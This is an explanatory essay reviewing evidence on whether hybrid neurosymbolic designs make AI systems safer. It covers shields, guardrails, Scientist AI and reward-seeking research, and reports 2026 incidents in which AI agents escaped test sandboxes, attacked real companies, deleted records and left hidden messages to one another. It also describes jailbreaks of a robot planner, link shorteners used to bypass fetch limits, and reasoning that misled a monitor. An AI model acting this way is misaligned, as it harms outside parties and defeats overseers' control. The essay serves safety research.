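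These results describe o3 before safety training, mostly on programming tasks, and the researchers limit their claims to the situations they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking only under some conditions. These plausibly involve the amount and variety of training, but one failed replication isn't enough to establish that.

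A model that seeks reward doesn't always cheat. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could make a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. It decides against this because a grader would probably notice, so its good behaviour depends on the grader. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is cheating without any idea of what a grader is. Testing only for cheating would catch the boat but miss the model, which could behave very differently once it believed nobody was scoring it.

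### Why reward-seeking might spread

If attempts that involve thinking about the grader earn more reward, training will make such thinking more common. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. If each round of training multiplies the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their success rates, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises from 10% to about 12% after one round and 81% after 20.

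*Physics of RL* uses a similar but more detailed model to study training on many different tasks. A trick for one task helps with that task and perhaps a few like it, but the habit of working out what the grader will reward may help on every task. In the model, greater variety can therefore make reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. This happens only if the habit gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. The model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking attempts, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

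Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers have tested it on language models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. This does not mean that training always favours reward-seeking, since ordinary skills such as arithmetic also work across many tasks.

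Training can even spread a trait that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by average reward. In a small simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A second trait became more common when it happened to accompany quality, and less common when it accompanied a lack of quality. If no action displayed the trait at the start, training could not produce it.

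A developer who writes a reward function therefore hasn't necessarily written the trained model's goals. Planners like LeCun's have an advantage here, at least where the objective is short and readable. Højmark and colleagues needed thousands of fictional documents to learn something about o3 that an engineer could read directly from a planner's code. The advantage would shrink if large trained networks computed the planner's objective, and even a readable objective can be open to specification gaming.

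The aims that training produces also differ in how far into the future they extend. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a classic reward-seeker aims for a high score on its current task, but other, equally plausible aims carry different risks. The delivery robot example suggests one reason, which is that a model gains little from protecting its future if its aims cover only the next ten minutes, but much more if it aims to influence later versions of itself.

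### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to keep explicit knowledge but remove the goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but does not act. Its two main parts are a world model, which produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system has no planner and is not rewarded for changing the world.

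Keeping several theories matters for safety. Suppose someone asks whether an action would cause serious harm, and two theories fit the evidence. The likelier one, with a probability of 0.7, puts the chance of harm at 1%. The other, with a probability of 0.3, puts it at 40%. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.127, or nearly 13%. A system that used only the likelier theory would report 1%. The calculation can't include a theory that is missing from the world model. The faulty regulator exposed the same gap in the water tank's shield.

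A language model can pick up people's aims by imitating what they write, whereas Scientist AI would treat the same text as evidence and try to explain why it was written. If a post praises a drug, Scientist AI might infer that the drug works, or that the writer sells it.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to do scientific research, to act as a guardrail around other AIs, and to study how to build more powerful AI safely. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance were too high. The agent could be an ordinary language model, but the whole scheme would still be a hybrid, with one learned system checking another and people choosing the threshold.

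Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, says that Scientist AI will first be used to evaluate the actions of systems such as Claude and Gemini. The article also describes Scientist AI as having no goals and no instinct to survive, but so far this describes only the design. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and nobody outside LawZero has been able to test whether a finished system has these properties.

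### From tool to agent

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen anticipated this kind of proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only gives information, and people decide what to do with it. Gwern thinks tool AIs will lose to agents for two reasons. People are slow, so a company that lets its AI act directly will beat one that waits for somebody to approve each step. Agents should also become more intelligent, because it helps them learn if they can choose which experiment to run, which data to study and which line of thought gets more computing time.

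Language models have largely followed this path. They began as predictors of text, and developers then gave them tools and trained them to complete tasks. Some of the resulting agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

Scientist AI would also be easy to convert. A programmer could list the hospital robot's possible movements, ask the model for the probability that each one gets the medicine delivered, carry out the most promising one, and repeat. These few lines of code would turn a system with no goals into LeCun's planner, with the same reason to avoid the nurse. A better world model would make the resulting agent more capable. LawZero can leave this code out, but anyone who obtained the model could add it.

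The conversion is at least visible, because the goal would be in the added code, where an engineer could find it and insert a question about harm before each action. Reward-seeking in o3 was not in a separate piece of code that an engineer could find and change. The separation therefore helps a developer who wants to keep control, but it doesn't stop one who is willing to give it up.

Gwern's first reason applies less to a guardrail, which doesn't have to compete with agents. A company can add a guardrail and still run its agent at full speed if the checks are fast and cheap. His second reason is harder to answer. To judge a new cyberattack or an unfamiliar experiment, the guardrail may need knowledge that the agent gained by acting. It may fall behind the systems it is supposed to check unless it can request experiments of its own, but then it starts to become an agent.

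A capable agent could also search for actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as harmless, much as the planner in the maze found routes that its world model misjudged. The company running the agent would choose the threshold. If a limit of 1% blocked too many profitable actions, the company could raise it to 5% without changing Scientist AI.

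## What have direct comparisons found?

Arguments about shields, planners and proofs can be used to predict how a design should behave, but researchers have rarely tested whether hybrids are safer by measuring them directly against neural networks. *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) came closest, comparing deep learning with inductive logic programming, a symbolic way of learning from examples, on six safety properties.

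An inductive logic programming system receives background facts and two sets of examples, one that its rules should cover and one that they should exclude. It then searches for logical rules that fit both. For example, it might learn "enter if the door is open and no person is present" from a log of rooms that the hospital robot was right or wrong to enter, with facts about who was inside and which doors were open. The rule is learned from data, as a network's weights are, but people can read it.

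### Logic programs and deep networks

| Property | Logic programs | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying requirements | The user adds a requirement as a logical statement | Most methods only penalise violations during training |
| Robustness to changed input | Renaming things or repeating examples makes no difference, but reversing one example can change every rule | Small changes usually matter little, unless somebody has chosen them to mislead |
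| Control over the learner's assumptions | The user limits the form and length of the rules | The user picks the architecture, but nobody fully understands which solutions training prefers |
| Verification | Hard in the worst case, often easy in practice | Hard in the worst case, and feasible only for fairly small networks |
| Editing after training | The user adds or removes a rule | Further training changes the model in ways that are hard to control |
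| Transparency | The model is its own explanation | Explaining the model is a research field in itself |

Leech and colleagues conclude that logic programs could have many of these advantages in the fields where they already work. They also note that human values are hard to write in logic, and that a user who restricts the rules tightly enough to get good results may almost be writing the program by hand. The evidence on transparency includes a study of only 16 people, in which reading the learned program helped participants apply a concept they could not work out for themselves, though more complicated programs helped less.

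The comparison draws on earlier research and argument, not on an experiment that trained the two kinds of system side by side. The systems also differed greatly in ability. Inductive logic programming needs data that someone has already put into symbols, and deep learning had overtaken it even in former strengths such as chemistry and protein-structure prediction. Leech and colleagues point out that inductive logic programming had only about 130 researchers worldwide, while a single deep-learning laboratory had about 420, so its results may understate its potential. Parts of the column on networks are out of date, since researchers can now edit some facts inside language models and describe what many neurons do.

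They are less positive about hybrids. Joining logic programs to neural networks would let logic programs handle images and other messy data, but the combinations they examined tended to lose the safety properties that made logic attractive. They suggest keeping the two separate. People would give the logic system examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, the system would turn these into readable rules, and people would check and correct the rules before passing them to another learning system.

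Several later experiments similarly keep the parts separate and give a symbolic component final control over a network's actions. That component can still be verified, but this doesn't make the whole system transparent.

### Training under a proof

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL, a hybrid system for agents that learn by trial and reward. A network proposes each action, and a shield checks it against a worst-case model of the environment. If the action could lead outside a region that a verifier has proved safe, a simple symbolic controller acts instead.

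The proof covers the controller and the region, so nobody has to verify the network. The best verification tools of the time failed to verify any of the networks from these experiments within half an hour. REVEL also replaces its controller as training proceeds. Each new version imitates the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe, which lets the safe region adapt to what the network has learned.

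The researchers tested REVEL on ten simulated control tasks against two purely neural methods. One penalised the agent for violating safety rules, and the other, constrained policy optimisation, tries to keep expected violations below a limit. Both methods broke the safety rules in eight of the ten tasks. The table shows the average number of violations per training run for six tasks.

| Task | Violations with a penalty | Violations with constrained optimisation | Share of REVEL's training time spent on the shield |
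|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Following another car | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 96 | 119 | 83% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Driving on a noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 93% |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

REVEL's proof rules out violations in all ten tasks, provided the worst-case model is correct. Performance suffered little. REVEL matched or beat the penalised network on seven tasks, and it beat a version of itself with a fixed shield on four. The main drawback was computing time. On a two-dimensional version of the noisy road, updating the shield took about seven hours, compared with about 16 minutes for the network.

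The researchers gave REVEL knowledge that the neural methods lacked. For every task, they wrote a worst-case model of the physics by hand and supplied a safe initial controller. As with DeepProbLog's addition test, we can't tell from the result how much the design helped and how much the supplied knowledge did.

A follow-up system, SPICE, works out the conditions that must hold before an action for its result to be safe. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, report that it performed about as well as existing safe-learning methods while committing fewer safety violations, though it did not eliminate them.

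### Shields that learn

Nobody could write a worst-case model by hand for every corridor in a hospital, so in much recent work the shield learns part of what it needs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a shield that estimates its model from experience with an "oracle" shield that has the true one. In most of the test environments, the two allowed about the same number of violations. One difficulty is that an exploring agent visits high-reward states more often, so the shield's estimates for those states become more certain, and they can seem safer than states the agent has rarely visited.

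Another experiment shows the drawback of a learned model more clearly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a hybrid without logical rules. A statistical model predicts where the agent could end up and how uncertain that prediction is. The shield allows an action only if a backup controller could then bring the agent back to a region known to be safe. Across ten simulated tasks with five training runs each, the shielded agent had some violations early on, while the statistical model was still inaccurate, but none by the end of training.

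The shielded agent's loss of performance varied greatly between tasks. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a target speed. The shielded agent earned an average reward of 30.7, while two constrained neural methods earned 152 and 171 and stayed safe 98% and 81% of the time. In one obstacle course, the shielded agent earned 22.9 without a violation, while the neural method with the highest reward, 34.2, was never safe. The researchers say these comparisons are not directly fair, because their agent starts with a backup controller and a safe region that the neural methods don't have.

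The most telling result came from a simulated robot that is supposed to hop forward without falling. The shielded robot never fell and earned 1,000 points, which is exactly the bonus for staying healthy for 1,000 steps. The score therefore suggests that the robot made no progress. The shield had also overridden the learned policy at every step, so the backup controller chose every action. The formal guarantee was weaker than the robot's perfect record, because the shield allowed a risk of one in 10,000 at each step, or up to 10% over 1,000 steps.

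The same study found that the learned policies were still unsafe without their shields at the end of training, so training with a shield had not taught the agents to be safe.

A shield can also slow learning. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shielded agent stayed safe throughout training and testing. It usually took slightly longer than the unshielded agent to reach its best performance, and much longer in a bridge-crossing task that left it few safe choices. It still earned more reward than two constrained neural methods, which learned to respect the safety limit but did not always learn to do the task well.

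### The same rules with more foresight

Most of these experiments change both the architecture and the available knowledge at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) includes a cleaner comparison between two agents that use the same logical safety rules but look different distances ahead. One checks only the next step, while the other checks the whole stretch of road up to the next junction before committing to it.

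A stretch is safe only if every step on it is safe, so the probability that it is safe is the product of the steps' probabilities of being safe, averaged over the ways the trip could go. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, the stretch is 0.99^10, or about 90%, safe. The agent can estimate this without a model of the town. After each step, it multiplies the safety of that step by its current estimate for the rest of the stretch and moves its old estimate towards the result.

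The shield then makes unsafe choices less likely without forbidding them. Suppose the agent would go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the shield gives left a 0.1 probability of being safe and right 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.08 for left and 0.18 for right. After rescaling so that these add up to 1, the agent still goes left 31% of the time, whereas a shield of the water-tank kind would block that choice.

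The researchers trained each method ten times on two simulated town maps. On the smaller map, three pedestrians stand on the shortest route during school hours. At each step the agent has a 30% chance of having to repeat its last move, so an agent that brakes just before reaching the pedestrians may fail to stop. Both shielded agents learned to reach the goal almost optimally. The one that judged whole stretches had 75% fewer violations than the one that checked single steps, or 98% fewer if it had practised estimating safety beforehand.

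On the larger map, agents had to take a long detour around a military zone to reach the goal. The agent that checked single steps had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent that judged whole stretches reached it, with 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent that chose among the same stretches and 83% fewer than a constrained neural agent.

Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and that the sensors make no mistakes. Reasoning shortcuts and missed detections violate these assumptions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the benefit would remain when they occur. But the large gain within a single set of rules suggests that the symbols alone explain only part of a shield's success, since the rest came here from a learned estimate of what would happen next.

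### Guarding a robot that takes orders in English

The experiments so far measure accidents. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested resistance to misuse, with a wheeled robot whose plans came from the language model GPT-4o. Their guard, RoboGuard, works in two stages:

1. A second language model reads a few written rules, such as not to harm anyone, and a map of what the robot has found around it. It turns them into formal requirements for this particular place, for example that the robot must not drive to the spot where a person is standing. This model never sees the user's messages, so a user can't talk it round.
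2. A conventional program checks the robot's plan against the requirements. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies.

The researchers wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or running into someone, and tried all 70 in three simulated settings. When the requests were direct, the unguarded robot complied 1.3% of the time. When the researchers used a known method to bypass a language model's safety training, the robot complied 92.3% of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Attackers who could see the guard's internal state and adapt to it raised the figure to 5.2%. The robot completed all ten harmless tasks with or without the guard, and each check required one extra call to a language model.

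On a real robot, the guard stopped all 35 harmful attempts that had succeeded without it, and all ten harmless tasks again worked. These samples are small enough that the guard could still miss up to about 8% of harmful attempts, assuming the attempts were independent, and could wrongly block one harmless task in five.

The checking program provably returns a plan that meets the formal requirements, so the failures came from the requirements. In some cases the language model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. The researchers also ran RoboGuard without letting this model reason step by step before it wrote the requirements. Successful attacks in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random. The logic was the same each time, so the guard's reliability was limited by the neural network that wrote the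 requirements. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map and does not protect a person missing from it.

RoboGuard is strong evidence that a separate guard can prevent misuse with little effect on ordinary work. It is weaker evidence that the logic itself helps, because the main comparison is with a robot that has no guard, and much of the benefit may come from hiding the user's messages from the second model. A fairer test of the symbolic part would give another language model the same rules, map and isolation, and let it approve or reject plans in plain English.

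### KataGo's weak opponents

KataGo, an open-source Go program far stronger than any human, shows that a hybrid can fail against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a conventional tree search explores the positions that could follow. KataGo has a perfect world model, since the rules of Go are exact, and an explicit objective.

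*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reports that opponents trained specifically against KataGo beat it in more than 97% of games when it ran at superhuman settings. The opponents lost to human amateurs, but they beat KataGo by leading it into positions that it badly misjudged. KataGo's tree search did not prevent these losses because it relies on the neural network to evaluate positions.

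In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three ways to defend such programs: training on positions like those that had caused the losses, training in repeated rounds against new opponents, and changing the network's architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

These KataGo games count against the idea that explicit search and exact rules are enough to make a system reliable. KataGo never made an illegal move because its rules forbade it, but those rules could not distinguish good legal moves from bad ones. Average results from ordinary games would have missed the weakness, which is a reason to be careful with shields tested only in ordinary conditions. The games did not compare hybrid and end-to-end designs, however, and a Go network without search might have done even worse.

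### How thin the evidence is

Systematic reviews show that most neurosymbolic research has aims other than safety. *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promises in Natural Language Processing?* (Hamilton et al., 2022) checked whether systems had achieved goals such as interpretability, reasoning, and learning from less data. The goals did not include human control or resistance to misuse. Systems that compile logic into the network met the most goals. Other design choices showed no clear link with success, and studies defined "reasoning" so differently that their conclusions did not always agree.

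In *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, Colelough and Regli (2025) screened 1,428 papers and kept 167, partly based on whether the code was available. About 63% dealt with learning and inference, and 28% with explainability or trustworthiness. Even the 28% is not a count of safety experiments, since a paper can propose a way to explain a system without testing whether the explanations prevent harm.

Mättas and colleagues survey 152 papers up to mid-2026, sorting them by what they try to improve, how the parts connect and what the symbolic part does. They find some evidence for 65 combinations of these, of which 23 concern performance and 20 concern reliability. Only two, based on five papers in total, fall under ethics, the category that includes alignment and human oversight. They attribute this partly to their own strict standard, which requires a record or policy that people can inspect and a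 procedure for acting on it. But they also call the thin evidence "itself a finding", because many papers state principles and few build them into a working system.

The largest group of its reliability measurements comes from systems that use rules only as penalties in training, and Mättas and colleagues warn against treating such results as guarantees.

Reviews that favour the approach don't supply the missing comparisons. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) judged 150 of 195 records eligible for *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, which argues that proper audits require combining neural networks with symbols. They included only papers that propose or evaluate a neurosymbolic design for auditing, so the survey can show what such designs offer, but it leaves out purely neural systems that might do the same job.

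Even the methods for testing whole hybrids are immature. In *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (2024), Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues found no earlier survey of how to test and verify neurosymbolic systems. They concluded that existing methods can partly check the neural and symbolic parts separately, but that the field needs frameworks for testing them together.

### The experiment nobody has reported

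None of these studies compares a hybrid with an equally capable end-to-end system in an open-ended setting and measures whether people stay in control. KataGo only plays Go, and REVEL and the learned shields work in small simulations with a fixed list of unsafe states. RoboGuard's robot has a short list of possible actions, and its tests involve a malicious user rather than a robot with aims of its own.

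Researchers could build a better test from existing parts. They could test one capable language model on the same long task, with the same tools and the same limits written in its instructions, both with and without a symbolic checker that enforces those limits. The task would have to reward the model for breaking a limit, as in the test by Højmark and colleagues, where a restricted tool was the only way to finish a program. The researchers would count completed tasks, broken limits, and attempts to disable the checker, mislabel an action so that it passes, or avoid being switched off.

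The last group of measurements matters most for loss of control. A checker might cut the number of broken limits to zero while the model made more and more attempts to get around it, and a study that recorded only successful violations would miss those attempts. Researchers should also run the second version again with the checker removed, as the recovery-based study did with its shield, to see whether the model had learned to stay within the limits or only relied on the checker to enforce them.

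## What do hybrid systems already in use show?

Hybrid systems already write software, drive taxis and keep aircraft from colliding. Their records cover far more activity than tests in any simulated maze or car park. But nobody set them up as experiments, so it is often hard to tell which part of a system caused a good or bad result.

### Is Claude Code a hybrid?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a language model wrapped in conventional software. Marcus called it neurosymbolic in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), written after the agent's source code leaked. His evidence was 3,167 lines of conventional code at its centre, much of it one long series of if-then tests with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus thinks Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic to match patterns exactly, and he takes it as vindication of what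 he has argued for 25 years.

One of his readers replied that developers had wrapped language models in conventional code almost from the start. GPT-3's developers, for example, used simple string matching to check its text for forbidden content. If that is right, the dispute was about whether the reasoning itself needs symbols, since nobody seriously disputed that a neural network could call a program or run inside one.

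In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus quotes one opponent, the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside". Marcus answers that a model with a Python interpreter has a program inside, and that models do much better on hard tests when they can use such tools. This is a fair reply about ability, but it doesn't show whether the tools make a model safer. Marcus doesn't claim that Claude Code is trustworthy. He calls its symbolic part "a mess" and treats neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point for trustworthy systems. Claude Code's program also isn't easy to check by reading, because it has 486 branch points, and just 20 independent if-then tests allow more than a million paths through a program.

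Under the loose definition of "neurosymbolic", Claude Code is a success for hybrids, but the agents that broke into outside companies' computers in 2026 were hybrids too, because they were also language models running tools inside a harness. Under the strict definition, if-then code around a model doesn't make a system neurosymbolic, so neither Claude Code's success nor the break-ins are evidence about neurosymbolic AI.

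### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic disclosed three of the break-ins in July 2026 and added a fourth in a longer report in September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

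Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and deleted some of its records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

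Anthropic first explained the incidents as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from the middle of its attack and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

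Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later cases that the company considers much less serious, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, and got data that was behind a fee or an access token. In another case, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. This matters for symbolic limits because a short link hides its destination, so a rule that inspects only the address it is given can work exactly as written and still approve a page it was meant to block.

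### Were the sandboxes to blame?

LeCun thinks the incidents of 2026 reflect badly on the companies' engineers but give no reason to fear AI. He told Fortune that the incidents were "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

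Anthropic agrees that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. But poor isolation can't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

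LeCun was also talking about OpenAI's agents, which in July compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents did face a barrier, but according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, they reached the internet through an internal service that supplied their software packages. They also left files there as messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

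The agents were doing what people had asked only in that they were still trying to finish the exercise. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, they pursued their task by means nobody wanted. A better sandbox removes some of those means. LeCun's own planner would need one too, because a search for the best-scoring plan can find a leak in a sandbox as easily as an error in a world model.

### What the companies changed

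Many of the remedies involved no AI. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection, starting with containment during research. OpenAI now trains its most capable models offline, inside three nested barriers. The sentence in Anthropic's prompts about having no internet access did not block any connections, but a network block works whatever the model infers about its surroundings.

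OpenAI also built a central halt system, described in its *Control Room*, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the halt system itself fails. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function, but somebody still has to decide to stop. On 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that it took another two and a half hours to stop the work. A faster halt system would shorten only the part of that delay that came after the decision to stop.

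An isolated model also can't do much of the work people want from it, because it has no internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research. Once employees or customers use a model, the company relies more on the model's training and on classifiers, which are learned programs that judge whether a request or action is dangerous.

Claude Code has an optional guard, called auto mode, that combines explicit rules with a learned classifier. The rules allow some actions, the classifier checks the rest before they run, and conventional code blocks whatever the classifier rejects. After three rejections in a row, the user has to decide. Anthropic had not used this guard in the cybersecurity exercises, so it tested afterwards which of the models' actions the guard would have blocked.

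| Model | What it attacked | Share of its actions the guard would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI, and systems that installed its package | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as its target | 55% |
| Internal research model | Unrelated outside accounts | 7% |

The blocking code would have been equally strict each time. The figures differ because the classifier rated the actions differently, and the research model's attack looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped pursuing its real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action.

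Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews records of a model's work afterward. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. RoboGuard hides the user's messages from the model that writes its safety requirements for a similar reason. In both cases the protection comes from controlling what a neural network reads, which doesn't require formal logic.

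Training made a difference as well. In simulated tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects the newer models improved mainly because it had removed training tasks that rewarded cheating. But in a simulated version of the original exercise, Mythos 5.1 still did something severely harmful in 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that its surroundings were simulated.

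These incidents support putting enforced limits around a neural model, because disconnecting a cable would have worked when an instruction did not. They also show that such limits can fail when someone misconfigures a setting or overlooks a service that offers a way out. They are poor evidence for replacing the neural model with a more symbolic one, because no such agent attempted the same exercises.

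### Driverless taxis

Unlike the agents, self-driving cars have crash rates measured over millions of miles. Waymo's taxis are hybrids in which a separate layer checks the learned model's plans. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the taxis' crash rates on trips without a human driver with those of people driving in the same cities: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

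Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. All the researchers worked for Waymo, but their results agree with a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

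The mileage is still too low to conclude much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.3 crash deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average human driving would produce fewer than one death. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles, and at the same rate that distance would produce between two and three.

Both studies compare a hybrid system with human drivers. To find out whether the hybrid design makes driving safer, researchers would have to compare it with an end-to-end network, most obviously Tesla's. But the two companies' cars also differed in many other ways in 2025, when Tesla began its own taxi service in Austin.

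| | Waymo's taxis | Tesla's cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | Cameras |
| Maps | Detailed maps prepared in advance | Designed to drive without such maps |
| Where they drive | Chosen parts of a few cities | Most roads, including motorways |
| People | Nobody at the wheel, with remote staff who can advise the car | A driver or employee expected to step in |
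| Crash reports to the regulator | Descriptions published | Descriptions withheld as confidential |

Differences in sensors, human supervision or roads could outweigh the effect of the architecture. On a dark road, lidar can detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses, whichever kind of program interprets the data. Tesla publishes its own figures for miles driven between crashes, but human drivers may have prevented many crashes in those miles. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that uses them more will look safer.

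Crash reporting also affects the comparison with human drivers. The US road-safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, but companies that run driverless cars have to report even minor crashes. Ignoring this difference would make driverless cars look worse than they are.

Cars of both designs have broken basic traffic laws. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Two months later Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses, including at least 19 times in Austin. Waymo's software has a layer that enforces traffic rules, but it did not prevent these violations. We can't use these counts to compare how often the two designs break the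 law, because the fleets differ so much in size and use.

Waymo could answer part of the question by replaying the same trips in simulation with the checking layer switched off and counting the extra collisions. Because the sensors, maps and streets would stay the same, the count would measure what the layer contributes to Waymo's own model.

### Sensible rules, wrong concepts

Two accidents involving other companies' cars show what happens when the learned part of a hybrid passes on the wrong concept. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car was supposed to pull over after a side impact. It did so with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres.

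Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is dangerous. But to apply the rule correctly, the software had to recognise that a person was under the car, and it did not.

In the earlier accident, in March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A larger training set alone would not have fixed that omission.

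### Collision avoidance in aircraft

AI companies often look to aviation as a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as aviation's. Aircraft provide the best working examples of a simple, trusted program that overrides a more capable but less predictable controller, though in most of them that controller is a human pilot.

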